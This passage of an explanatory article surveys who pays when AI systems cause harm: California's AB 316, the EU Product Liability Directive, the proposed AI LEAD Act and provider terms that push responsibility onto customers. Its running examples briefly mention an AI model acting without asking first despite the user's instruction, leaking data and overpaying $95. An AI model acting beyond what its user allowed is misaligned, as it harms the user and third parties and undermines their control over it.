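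California has put the tribunal's main point into a statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute doesn't use any of the three questions to decide who is liable, and the victim still has to show why a particular person or company should pay. In the class case, the user could still point out that she had told the assistant to ask first.

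Product liability law goes further and makes producers pay for defects without proof that they were careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to AI systems that go on the market after 9 December 2026, but it mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help with an overpriced kettle. In the US, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). These rules come closest to possession, since the producer determines how the product works, but a producer can be liable for a defect it couldn't have noticed in a particular customer's account.

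Providers' contracts often shift the cost the other way. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider's updated commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Google tells users of Gemini much the same. Such terms apply because the customer accepted them, regardless of whether the customer initiated the act, could have stopped it or had a right to it.

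A contract generally binds only the parties to it. In the class case, the provider's terms also make the user responsible for whatever the assistant does. But the cloud company and the people whose data leaked never agreed to those terms, so they could still sue the provider. The terms would matter more if the user had promised to reimburse the provider for such claims.

The Singapore group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility to the next, consumers will bear the risk, though they are often the least able to understand or avoid it. Some countries, including Singapore, already limit such disclaimers by law. The AI LEAD Act has a part headed "Unconscionable liability limitations", according to the table of contents on congress.wiki. The group also suggested requiring companies to keep records and, in some cases, presuming facts in the victim's favour. Either would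 help Ana, because the provider probably holds most of the evidence of why her assistant paid $95.
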